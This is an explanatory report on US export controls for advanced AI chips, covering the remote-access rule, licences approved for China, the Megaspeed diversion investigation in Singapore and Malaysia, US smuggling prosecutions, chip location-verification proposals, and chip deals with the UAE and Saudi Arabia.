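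The presumption of knowledge is probably the strongest part of the rule because it works without inspections. A large chip supplier has much more to lose from an American penalty than from turning away one data centre. A small dealer in used servers with no American business has less to fear, and the documents it collects may be worth little. By analogy, a safety rule enforced through chip suppliers would face the same difficulty, and the operator would have to find out what the customer was training as well as who the customer was.

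### Eleven officers abroad

The bureau has few people to check the companies' work. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that 11 export control officers carry out checks overseas, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. That is one officer for about every 70 foreign data centre projects, built or planned, in Richardson and colleagues' sample. The officers also have to check other goods with both civilian and military uses.

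David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the hearing that chips were being smuggled and that stopping diversion was his office's priority. He said the bureau had collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025, more than its funding of about $191 million. These figures do not measure how many violations the bureau missed, and a few large cases can make up most of such a total.

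Peters mentioned settlements of $95 million with Cadence Design Systems and $252 million with Applied Materials. Together they exceed the figure for 2025, so at least part of that money must belong to another year. Both companies are American, so neither case shows that the bureau can collect from a shell company in Southeast Asia. Peters wanted higher penalties, perhaps starting at four times the value of the unlawful transaction. That would raise the risk for suppliers with assets in the United States. If a foreign operator has no US assets, the bureau's main threat is to cut off its future chips, for example by adding it to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence.

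### The government's case and the objections

The bureau mainly argues that rented chips can do the same work as purchased ones. Wherever the data centre was, a Chinese company could use them to train and run models that help to develop weapons, plan cyberattacks or spread disinformation. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to keep remote computing from undermining existing restrictions. The argument is persuasive if one accepts those restrictions, because it was hard to justify refusing to sell a company 1,000 chips while allowing it to rent 1,000 of the same chips abroad.

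The bureau's legal power to do this is less certain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring cloud computing under export law. The bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that the bureau's authority for parts of the rule is unclear, and a company facing a penalty could argue that the bureau would not have wanted a new statute if the existing one were enough.

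The bureau may not fully support the rule, either. The press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Commerce Department officials, however, must now find violations.

Compliance costs fall on many companies that have no Chinese customers. A data centre in Germany has to show its supplier how it screens customers before it can buy more chips, although Katten stresses that it can still buy them for ordinary European use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate total processing performance (TPP) across all their customers, and some may have to renegotiate contracts so that customers disclose whom they serve. Unclear definitions add to the cost because a cautious operator may turn away lawful customers. Neither law firm estimates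 the total cost.

The United States is pressuring other governments more explicitly than usual. The Bureau of Industry and Security has announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the United States may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or lowering their status in its export control system. This can get help from a host state without a treaty, but it might also encourage that state to look for chips elsewhere.

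The rule tightens controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, to stop Chinese companies from having their designs made abroad. It also affects some friendly countries at once. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless they already have the bureau's approval.

Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to take necessary measures. Days earlier, Malaysia had said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. It was investigating possible diversion by the computing provider Megaspeed at the time.

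### Nearly 900,000 chips approved for China

The hardest objection for the government to answer concerns its own licences. On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Representative Brian Mast released licensing records that are normally confidential (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). They showed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips.

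The chips were Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as an H100, and AMD's MI325X, which has more. The 879,000 chips therefore have a combined TPP of at least 13.9 billion, nearly 1,200 times the threshold for renting. Tencent's share alone is almost 200 times the threshold. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it astonishing that so many chips went to companies on the Pentagon's list and questioned whether the department had seriously reviewed the risks.

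The department says in its defence that it followed a published policy with conditions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and it may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the exporter must give the bureau a list of any users in China and seven other places.

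The H200 is also less powerful than Nvidia's newer chips, which Chinese companies still cannot normally buy. And the remote access rule does not ban rentals, since the bureau will also consider those applications case by case. The two policies are less contradictory than they look from the numbers alone, but they are still inconsistent. The January policy covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, but keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies elsewhere. Tencent would therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one it owned in Malaysia, even though American officials would probably find it easier to arrange an inspection in Malaysia. An outside operator can also cut off a tenant that breaks the rules, but nobody outside China can switch off a chip that Tencent has installed there.

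Approval did not necessarily lead to delivery. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The published records do not show how many of the 879,000 chips reached their buyers.

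## The Megaspeed investigation in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States

Investigators in three countries have been trying to establish whether smugglers took Nvidia chips to China from Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, or whether Chinese customers rented the chips where they were. The United States began looking into the company in 2024, Singapore in February 2025 and Malaysia in November 2026. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has cooperated with American inspections. By early December 2026, none of the three governments had publicly found that it broke export controls or published an account of where its chips were.

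### The company and its purchases

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the foreign arm of a Chinese video game developer, and was registered in Singapore in 2015. The Associated Press traced its later history in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In March 2023 the company took its present name, and all its shares passed to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who became a director the same month. By November 2023 she was no longer a director, and the shares belonged to an entity owned by the Singaporean businessman Tan Yong Pong.

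She had left on paper, but American officials interviewed her as the company's chief executive in June 2025, Singapore's government describes her as one of its key controllers, and Megaspeed itself dates her departure to 30 August 2025. Culper Research, a short seller that profits when share prices fall, cited an employee in May 2026 as saying that she was still the boss. Culper had a financial motive, but the two governments' accounts are enough to show that a company register may not show who runs a company. A supplier that used the register for its know-your-customer checks in 2024 would have found Tan and could easily have missed the chief executive.

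Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. If each H100 and its share of a server cost $40,000, that sum would buy 115,000 H100s, which would draw about 115 megawatts. According to corporate records in Singapore, the company's total assets rose roughly ninetyfold during 2024, to almost $3 billion.

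Megaspeed brought chips into Malaysia through a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which installs its own servers in rented data centre space. According to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*, the Financial Times reported that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, financed Speedmatrix and that Speedmatrix pledged its business as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. The Chinese financing gave investigators a reason to ask who was using the chips, though it did not in itself breach export controls.

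### Two investigations of the same company

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. That date comes from a November 2026 joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's police and customs service started investigating several companies and their officers in February 2025. No other country had asked them to, and they did not know that the Americans were already interested in Megaspeed.

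The two governments were also investigating different offences. Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally, so its police could not charge anyone with breaking the American rules. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce such controls, although it would enforce those that countries had agreed on together, as Chua reports in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. The police could, however, investigate fraud. A buyer that told a server maker it would use the servers itself, but meant to pass them on, might have committed an offence in Singapore regardless of American law.

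Singapore has brought charges of this kind in a separate case. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) alleges that three men conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to mislead the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus by telling them that a company in the Aperia Group would be the end user. The police blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about 55 million Singapore dollars and seized about a million more in bank accounts. Singapore can therefore impose serious financial losses on suspects who have property there, if it can prove that a declaration was false.

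Proving that is difficult because most of the evidence is abroad. The companies under investigation bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia without selling them in Singapore. The police wanted to know whether the servers then went somewhere else. They could read the declarations in Singapore, but to check them they needed the manufacturer's records from the United States and the import and export records from Malaysia.

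In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark that senators later quoted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. He pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.

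On 24 June 2025 officers of the Bureau of Industry and Security visited Megaspeed in Singapore for a post-shipment verification, to check whether exported goods were where the buyer had said they would be. The check was voluntary, according to the Financial Express, as would be expected when American officers work abroad. The joint statement describes the visit as done with Singapore's police. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company through the visit, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. By then the two investigations had overlapped for about four months.

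The check alone could not have settled much. Officers in Singapore could question managers and read invoices, but the servers at issue had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore's police used the visit to interview Alice Huang the same day and impound her passport, because she did not live in Singapore and might otherwise have left.

### Eight months with a passport and too little evidence

Singapore's police and prosecutors met American authorities on 7 July 2025 and asked for help with Super Micro, the American company that had supplied servers. They said Super Micro was giving them only limited cooperation. The company says it cooperated. A server maker's records can show which machines it sold, to whom, and what the buyer said about their use, so they would have been among the best evidence. From September, Singapore repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, and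 it says it still received little information or assistance.

The Justice Department had by then taken over the criminal side of the American investigation. Prosecutors may have wanted to protect their own case, which is a common reason to withhold evidence. The result was still odd, because the United States wanted other governments to stop the diversion of American chips, yet a government trying to trace such chips could not get an American supplier's records.

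In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the server declarations. Berita Harian's *MHA* directly links this to the limited information received from the United States and other jurisdictions. The police also judged that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They issued a stern warning, barred her from returning and gave back her passport on 26 February. She left the same day. Bloomberg later reported that she was in China, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

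The police finding does not establish where the servers went. The police could not prove that the declarations were false, or that Alice Huang was responsible for them. The finding also meant that investigators lost their easiest access to a witness. Huang was in Singapore for eight months while the United States had an open investigation, and the United States announced no charges against her. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since its investigation began.

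### Seventeen months to the Entity List

The "no sell" list was Nvidia's own decision, and its effect is unclear because buyers often get Nvidia's chips from server makers. Chris McGuire, the former US official who had criticised the licences for China, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix. Trade records from the data company Sayari show that a circuit board for Nvidia chips arrived for Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, according to The Business Times article *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. This single shipment is weak evidence of continued buying because it could have been a spare part or an old order.

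Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List would have applied to every supplier of controlled American goods, not just Nvidia. Members of Congress were aware of the company at least a year before that happened. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) complained in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that chips were reaching China through "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries", and gave Megaspeed as the latest example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but that the decision was the Commerce Department's.

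The department has not fully explained the delay, which may have had little to do with Megaspeed. It added no companies to the list between October 2025 and November 2026, and Reuters reported that it had held off listing more than 100 other companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, while the administration tried to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. According to New York Times reporting relayed by RedState, the Justice Department at one point asked Commerce agents to pause their work. The Commerce Department says its agents followed procedure.

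Pressure on the department grew in November 2026, when news broke that Alice Huang had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive and that some US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about that suspicion, and China called it groundless. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, as Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The other six include Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said it would use every legal means to challenge it.

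The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert chips, and did not have to prove that any had reached China. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and lower than the one Singapore's police had to meet. It makes the list useful when the evidence is spread across several countries, but outsiders can learn little from a listing about what happened.

McGuire objected that the listing omitted a footnote the department had used for Chinese companies in similar cases. The footnote extends a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that sending Megaspeed advanced AI chips was now unlawful wherever they were made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely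 supports the bureau, because a separate American rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. The omission might matter for less powerful foreign-made chips.

The November 2026 rule on remote access already required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Singapore, and the listing added a presumption that the department would refuse them. Neither measure affects the chips Megaspeed already has, except by making spare parts harder to get.

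### Malaysia's interests and its limited records

Malaysia was the servers' declared destination, and its government had good reasons to avoid a hasty accusation. Data centres accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, 55 of which were operating by November. Many of the projects depend on American chips, so the government also has a strong reason to keep Washington satisfied.

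Malaysia had known about the wider problem for more than a year and a half. In March 2025, after Singapore brought its first server fraud charges, Malaysia's then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said that police, customs and the communications regulator were investigating and in touch with Singapore. He promised action against any Malaysian company involved, as CNA reported in *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore*.

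His successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, was more cautious about Speedmatrix. On 12 November 2026 he said the government had no plans to investigate it and that he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres. That day he also said some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The next day his ministry announced that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. The following week Johari told journalists he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

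The statements are hard to reconcile, but the law explains some of the hesitation. Since July 2025, anyone who exports or re-exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through it, has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Some news reports wrongly give the date as July 2026. Giving customs false information about such goods is also an offence. But importing the chips requires no permit, and Malaysia, like Singapore, does not enforce another country's unilateral controls. If Speedmatrix kept its chips in Johor and rented them to a company in Shenzhen, Malaysia apparently had no law against it.

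Megaspeed's assets grew fastest in 2024, before Malaysia required this permit. If someone moved chips out of Malaysia that year, a missing permit would not show that they had broken Malaysian law. Customs officers would have to look for false declarations instead, and the chips would have been inside servers that an exporter could describe in general terms.

On 1 December 2026 Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, so that officials could record them and watch for later shipments. His remark was probably too broad, because his own ministry had said in November that Speedmatrix imported chips and that officials had visited data centres it occupied. But the ministry still had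 no register of importers.

Washington is better placed to make the list because it can demand sales records from Nvidia and the American server makers. The new licences and reports should also show who is buying chips for Malaysia. Older purchases would be harder to trace, because Nvidia's records might end with the server maker or a distributor. Even a complete list would show only who bought the chips and where the sellers thought they were going, so Malaysia would still have to compare it with its customs records and inspect the sites.

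### What a colocation operator knows

Malaysian officials cannot simply ask the building's owner, because many data centres work by colocation. A colocation operator provides space, electricity, cooling and a network connection, and the tenant brings its own servers. The operator measures each tenant's power use and controls who enters but, unlike a cloud company, does not manage the computers or the accounts on them.

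The building's operator has a contract with the tenant, such as Speedmatrix, but not with the tenant's customers. It could notice that a rack was drawing full power without knowing whether the work was for a Malaysian bank or a Chinese laboratory. It might see the tenant load fifty servers onto a lorry, but tenants also remove servers to repair, replace or sell them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that most operators are also bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that Malaysia had never required them to disclose such information.

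Malaysia's government now plans to require data centres to report their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The chip reports would cover only chips subject to American export controls. Johari has said that the government also needs to know who operates each site. The Digital Ministry expects to put its data centre bill before Parliament in 2027, so for now officials depend on what companies choose to tell them.

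The reports' usefulness will depend on details the government has not settled. If inspectors could compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, they could detect that a tenant had swapped 500 advanced chips for older ones, which a total such as "4,000 chips" would not reveal. Power readings might expose a large mismatch between declared chips and actual use, but they cannot give a reliable count. Since the building's operator often does not know the final customer, the law would have to require tenants and resellers to report as well.

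### Two smuggling prosecutions in the United States

The United States has had clearer results where part of the smuggling happened on its own territory. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that it said had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips out of the country. *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (Park, 2025) describes how buyers inside the United States concealed whom they were buying for. The network then stored the chips in American warehouses, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, and declared them as ordinary computer parts. Prosecutors also allege that one defendant helped stage sham inspections to mislead officials about where the chips were.

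An American citizen and his Texas company pleaded guilty, and officers arrested two other businessmen in the United States. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Some of the smuggled chips were H200s, which exporters might soon be able to ship to China under licence.

Prosecutors brought another case in March 2026, with an indictment alleging that AI technology, including servers from Super Micro, was unlawfully diverted to China. The senators who wrote to the Commerce Department about the case thought the alleged conduct looked like a deliberate attempt to evade the law. They also cited a Financial Times estimate that China had obtained at least $1 billion of advanced AI processors in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls. If that is right, the Gatekeeper network's entire known trade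 was worth less than a sixth of what reached China in those three months.

Gatekeeper depended on hidden buyers and false labels, while the Super Micro charges concern goods from a well-known manufacturer. In both cases, American courts had jurisdiction over important evidence. Prosecutors could search a warehouse in the United States or demand documents from an American supplier, whereas Singapore's police had to ask Washington for help with the same supplier.

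Information has flowed poorly from the United States to Singapore too. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in April 2026 that the United States had not approached his government to share information about any Singaporean involvement in the March indictment (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). He had argued earlier that no country could deal with an international supply chain alone. By November 2026 the United States had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but had not identified any of them as a defendant in the Megaspeed case.

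### Whether location checks would have found the chips

Much of the Megaspeed case depends on which country the chips are in, which technology in the chips could in principle help to establish. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of detecting diversion. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including site audits and electronic location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which companies could prepare for, when audits ought to be random or at very short notice. The alleged sham inspections in Operation Gatekeeper make this a reasonable worry.

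An electronic check can test a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that only it holds and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes five milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 500 kilometres. Johor is next to Singapore, but Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there could not reply to a server in Singapore over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for one in Johor unless someone had extracted its key.

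A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may be congested. A missing reply is even more ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, in storage or on a network with no outside connection. Investigators would probably suspect faults if 20 chips out of 10,000 stopped replying, but if 5,000 stopped in the same week, they would at least know which building to visit and which serial numbers to look for. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has had such a lead.

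In Megaspeed's case, working location checks would probably have shown whether large numbers of chips had left Malaysia, but they would not have shown who was using the chips that stayed. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Chips rented in this way would pass every location check, so finding their users requires customer records.

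The checks would also have had to be in place when Megaspeed was buying its chips. The March version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which applies to exported or transferred chips. Chips already in Johor would probably be exempt unless they changed hands. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips, which could answer the question sooner. Because the company is paying for the count, outsiders would have more reason to trust it if investigators could compare the serial numbers with records from Nvidia and the server makers.

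Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for American government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though software that a customer runs may be easier to tamper with than a check built into the chip. Nvidia also has less leverage over Megaspeed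 because it had already stopped selling to the company.

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to keep it in the final package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the one-year limit survives, the location requirement could take effect as late as the end of 2027.

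## Chip licences for the Gulf states in return for investment and security terms

Singapore and Malaysia do not enforce American export controls, so American officials looking for Megaspeed's chips needed help that neither government had agreed to give. The United States negotiated terms for large chip exports in advance with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both have the money and energy for big data centres but depend on foreign chips. Since October 2023, both have needed American licences for advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to more countries because Chinese organisations were using third countries to get restricted goods.

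### The terms announced in May 2025

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 would lead a consortium with American partners, according to the US Department of Commerce (2025), and large American cloud companies would use the site to serve the region. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) presents this as part of an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones.

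The official statements did not specify the chips. According to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*, the usual figure of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia processors a year comes from press reports about a pending deal. Lennart Heim estimated that 5 gigawatts could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or one chip per 2 kilowatts, according to Fast Company Middle East. At the reported rate, the campus would take five years to fill. The UAE would then have to finance another 5 gigawatts in the United States, about 25 times the 200 megawatts that *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, in December 2025.

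Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the Emirati data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services" throughout the region (Sun, 2025). TechRepublic's *In 'Major Milestone,' US and UAE Team Up* (2025) described this as exclusive access for American firms. This exclusivity can't have applied to every American chip in the country, because the United States later licensed chips to G42.

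Earlier that week, Trump had been in Saudi Arabia, where the government pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States. Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, also agreed large deals with American chipmakers. Mondaq (2026) describes the agreements with both countries as imposing strict security and reporting requirements on a select group of users.

### A first licence for 35,000 chips each

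On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, G42's full allocation would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus's power capacity, and would be 7% of the number of chips that the press had reported for a single year. Nvidia sometimes uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, which would double these figures, but the licence would still be small compared with the plan.

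The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said the licences depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave no details. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor whether the companies complied. The department did not list investment among the conditions, but the Emirati ambassador mentioned his country's investments in American data centres, energy and chipmaking when he welcomed the decision (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

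Investment therefore looks more like part of the political bargain than a legal term of the licence. The bureau can fine a company that breaks a licence condition about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, but it has no such penalty for a government that invests less than it promised.

### A list of approved buyers

The UAE's position improved sharply after it joined the American war against Iran in 2026. It carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. On 10 July the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most favourable export treatment, citing its support in the war as one reason (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). No other country in the Middle East has this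 status, not even Israel or Saudi Arabia (Semafor, *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*).

Some press coverage treated the change as an end to licensing, which Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects. Under the rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers:

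- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The state-backed investment firm MGX is not on the list, but the bureau intends to review licence applications involving it favourably.

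The rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 can buy, so the earlier allowance of 35,000 no longer constrains it, but its approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau announces otherwise. If G42 has not become an American company by then, it must apply to stay on the list. According to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become one, with mostly American investors. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

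If G42 were an American company, Washington would have a firmer legal claim over it than the origin of its chips provides, but officials would still need Emirati consent to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

### The UAE in the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access keeps this licence requirement and its exception for preapproved entities. The bureau was already enforcing the requirement in July, although Holland & Knight presents it as new. In July, the bureau relied on a worldwide licence requirement that it had stopped enforcing for most countries. The November rule abolished that worldwide requirement, so the bureau apparently had to name the UAE separately to keep the existing arrangement.

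The exemption covers every American company in Malaysia, but in the UAE it covers only those on the list, which did not include Anthropic in July.

Vetting for the list mainly covers the companies that hold the chips. Under the bureau's traditional view of cloud computing, a customer who only rents access is probably not an end user. But preapproval does not exempt a company from the separate control on renting to Chinese customers, so G42 could need a licence for such a rental even though it can import the chips without one.

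Saudi Arabia has no equivalent list. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored the older licence requirement for several country groups, including the one Saudi Arabia belongs to. Humain therefore still has to return to the Commerce Department when it wants more chips than its licence allows.

### Why delivery in stages gives more leverage

Delivering chips in stages gives the buyer a reason to keep to the terms and limits the supplier's losses if the buyer does not. Suppose the United States agrees to deliver 2.5 million chips to the UAE in five yearly batches of 500,000. If inspectors find after the first year that someone has sent chips on to China, the United States can withhold the other 2 million. In a single delivery, all 2.5 million would have reached the UAE before anyone could check how the buyer used them.

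This leverage shrinks with every batch. After the fourth year Washington has only 500,000 chips left to withhold, and after the fifth it has none. A buyer that expects no further deliveries could keep to the terms until the last delivery and then ignore them. But a data centre company will probably want the next generation of chips, which restores some leverage as long as American chips remain clearly better than the alternatives.

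Timing within each batch also matters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, when the developer has already paid for the building and its power supply. They estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. In their model, a one-year delay costs an American site of that size about $550 million over its lifetime. This is much less than a year's revenue because the site still earns most of the income later. The cost in the UAE would differ, but holding back chips for a gigawatt of finished buildings could plausibly cost their owner billions of dollars.

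Withholding the chips would also hurt American companies. It would delay Microsoft's and OpenAI's work if they are waiting for the building, and Nvidia would lose or postpone a sale. The July rule also makes this threat harder to use against G42, because the company no longer needs a new approval for each purchase. To stop deliveries before April 2027, the bureau would have to remove G42 from the list, impose another restriction or persuade suppliers to wait.

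The same schedule could in principle enforce a safety rule, for example by making each batch depend on whether developers at the site test their models. The published terms contain no such condition.

### What each side can do after the chips arrive

Installed chips keep working without a licence. In May 2026 guidance on buyers headquartered in China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". This wording suggests that the bureau might later order them to stop, but the order would work only if operators abroad obeyed it.

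Washington can refuse spare parts, updates and technical support, or put the operator on the Entity List, but these measures take time to hurt a data centre that is already working. If an American company operates the site, officials can act faster by ordering it to close a customer's account. If G42 operates it, Washington needs cooperation from G42 or the Emirati government. After delivery, Washington's control may therefore depend more on who operates the data centre than on how many chips it has.

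The UAE has its own leverage. As the host state, it can refuse entry to inspectors, cut off electricity or take over a site. It can also delay the promised investment, but money already spent is harder to withdraw, and an Emirati-financed data centre in Texas would be subject to American courts.

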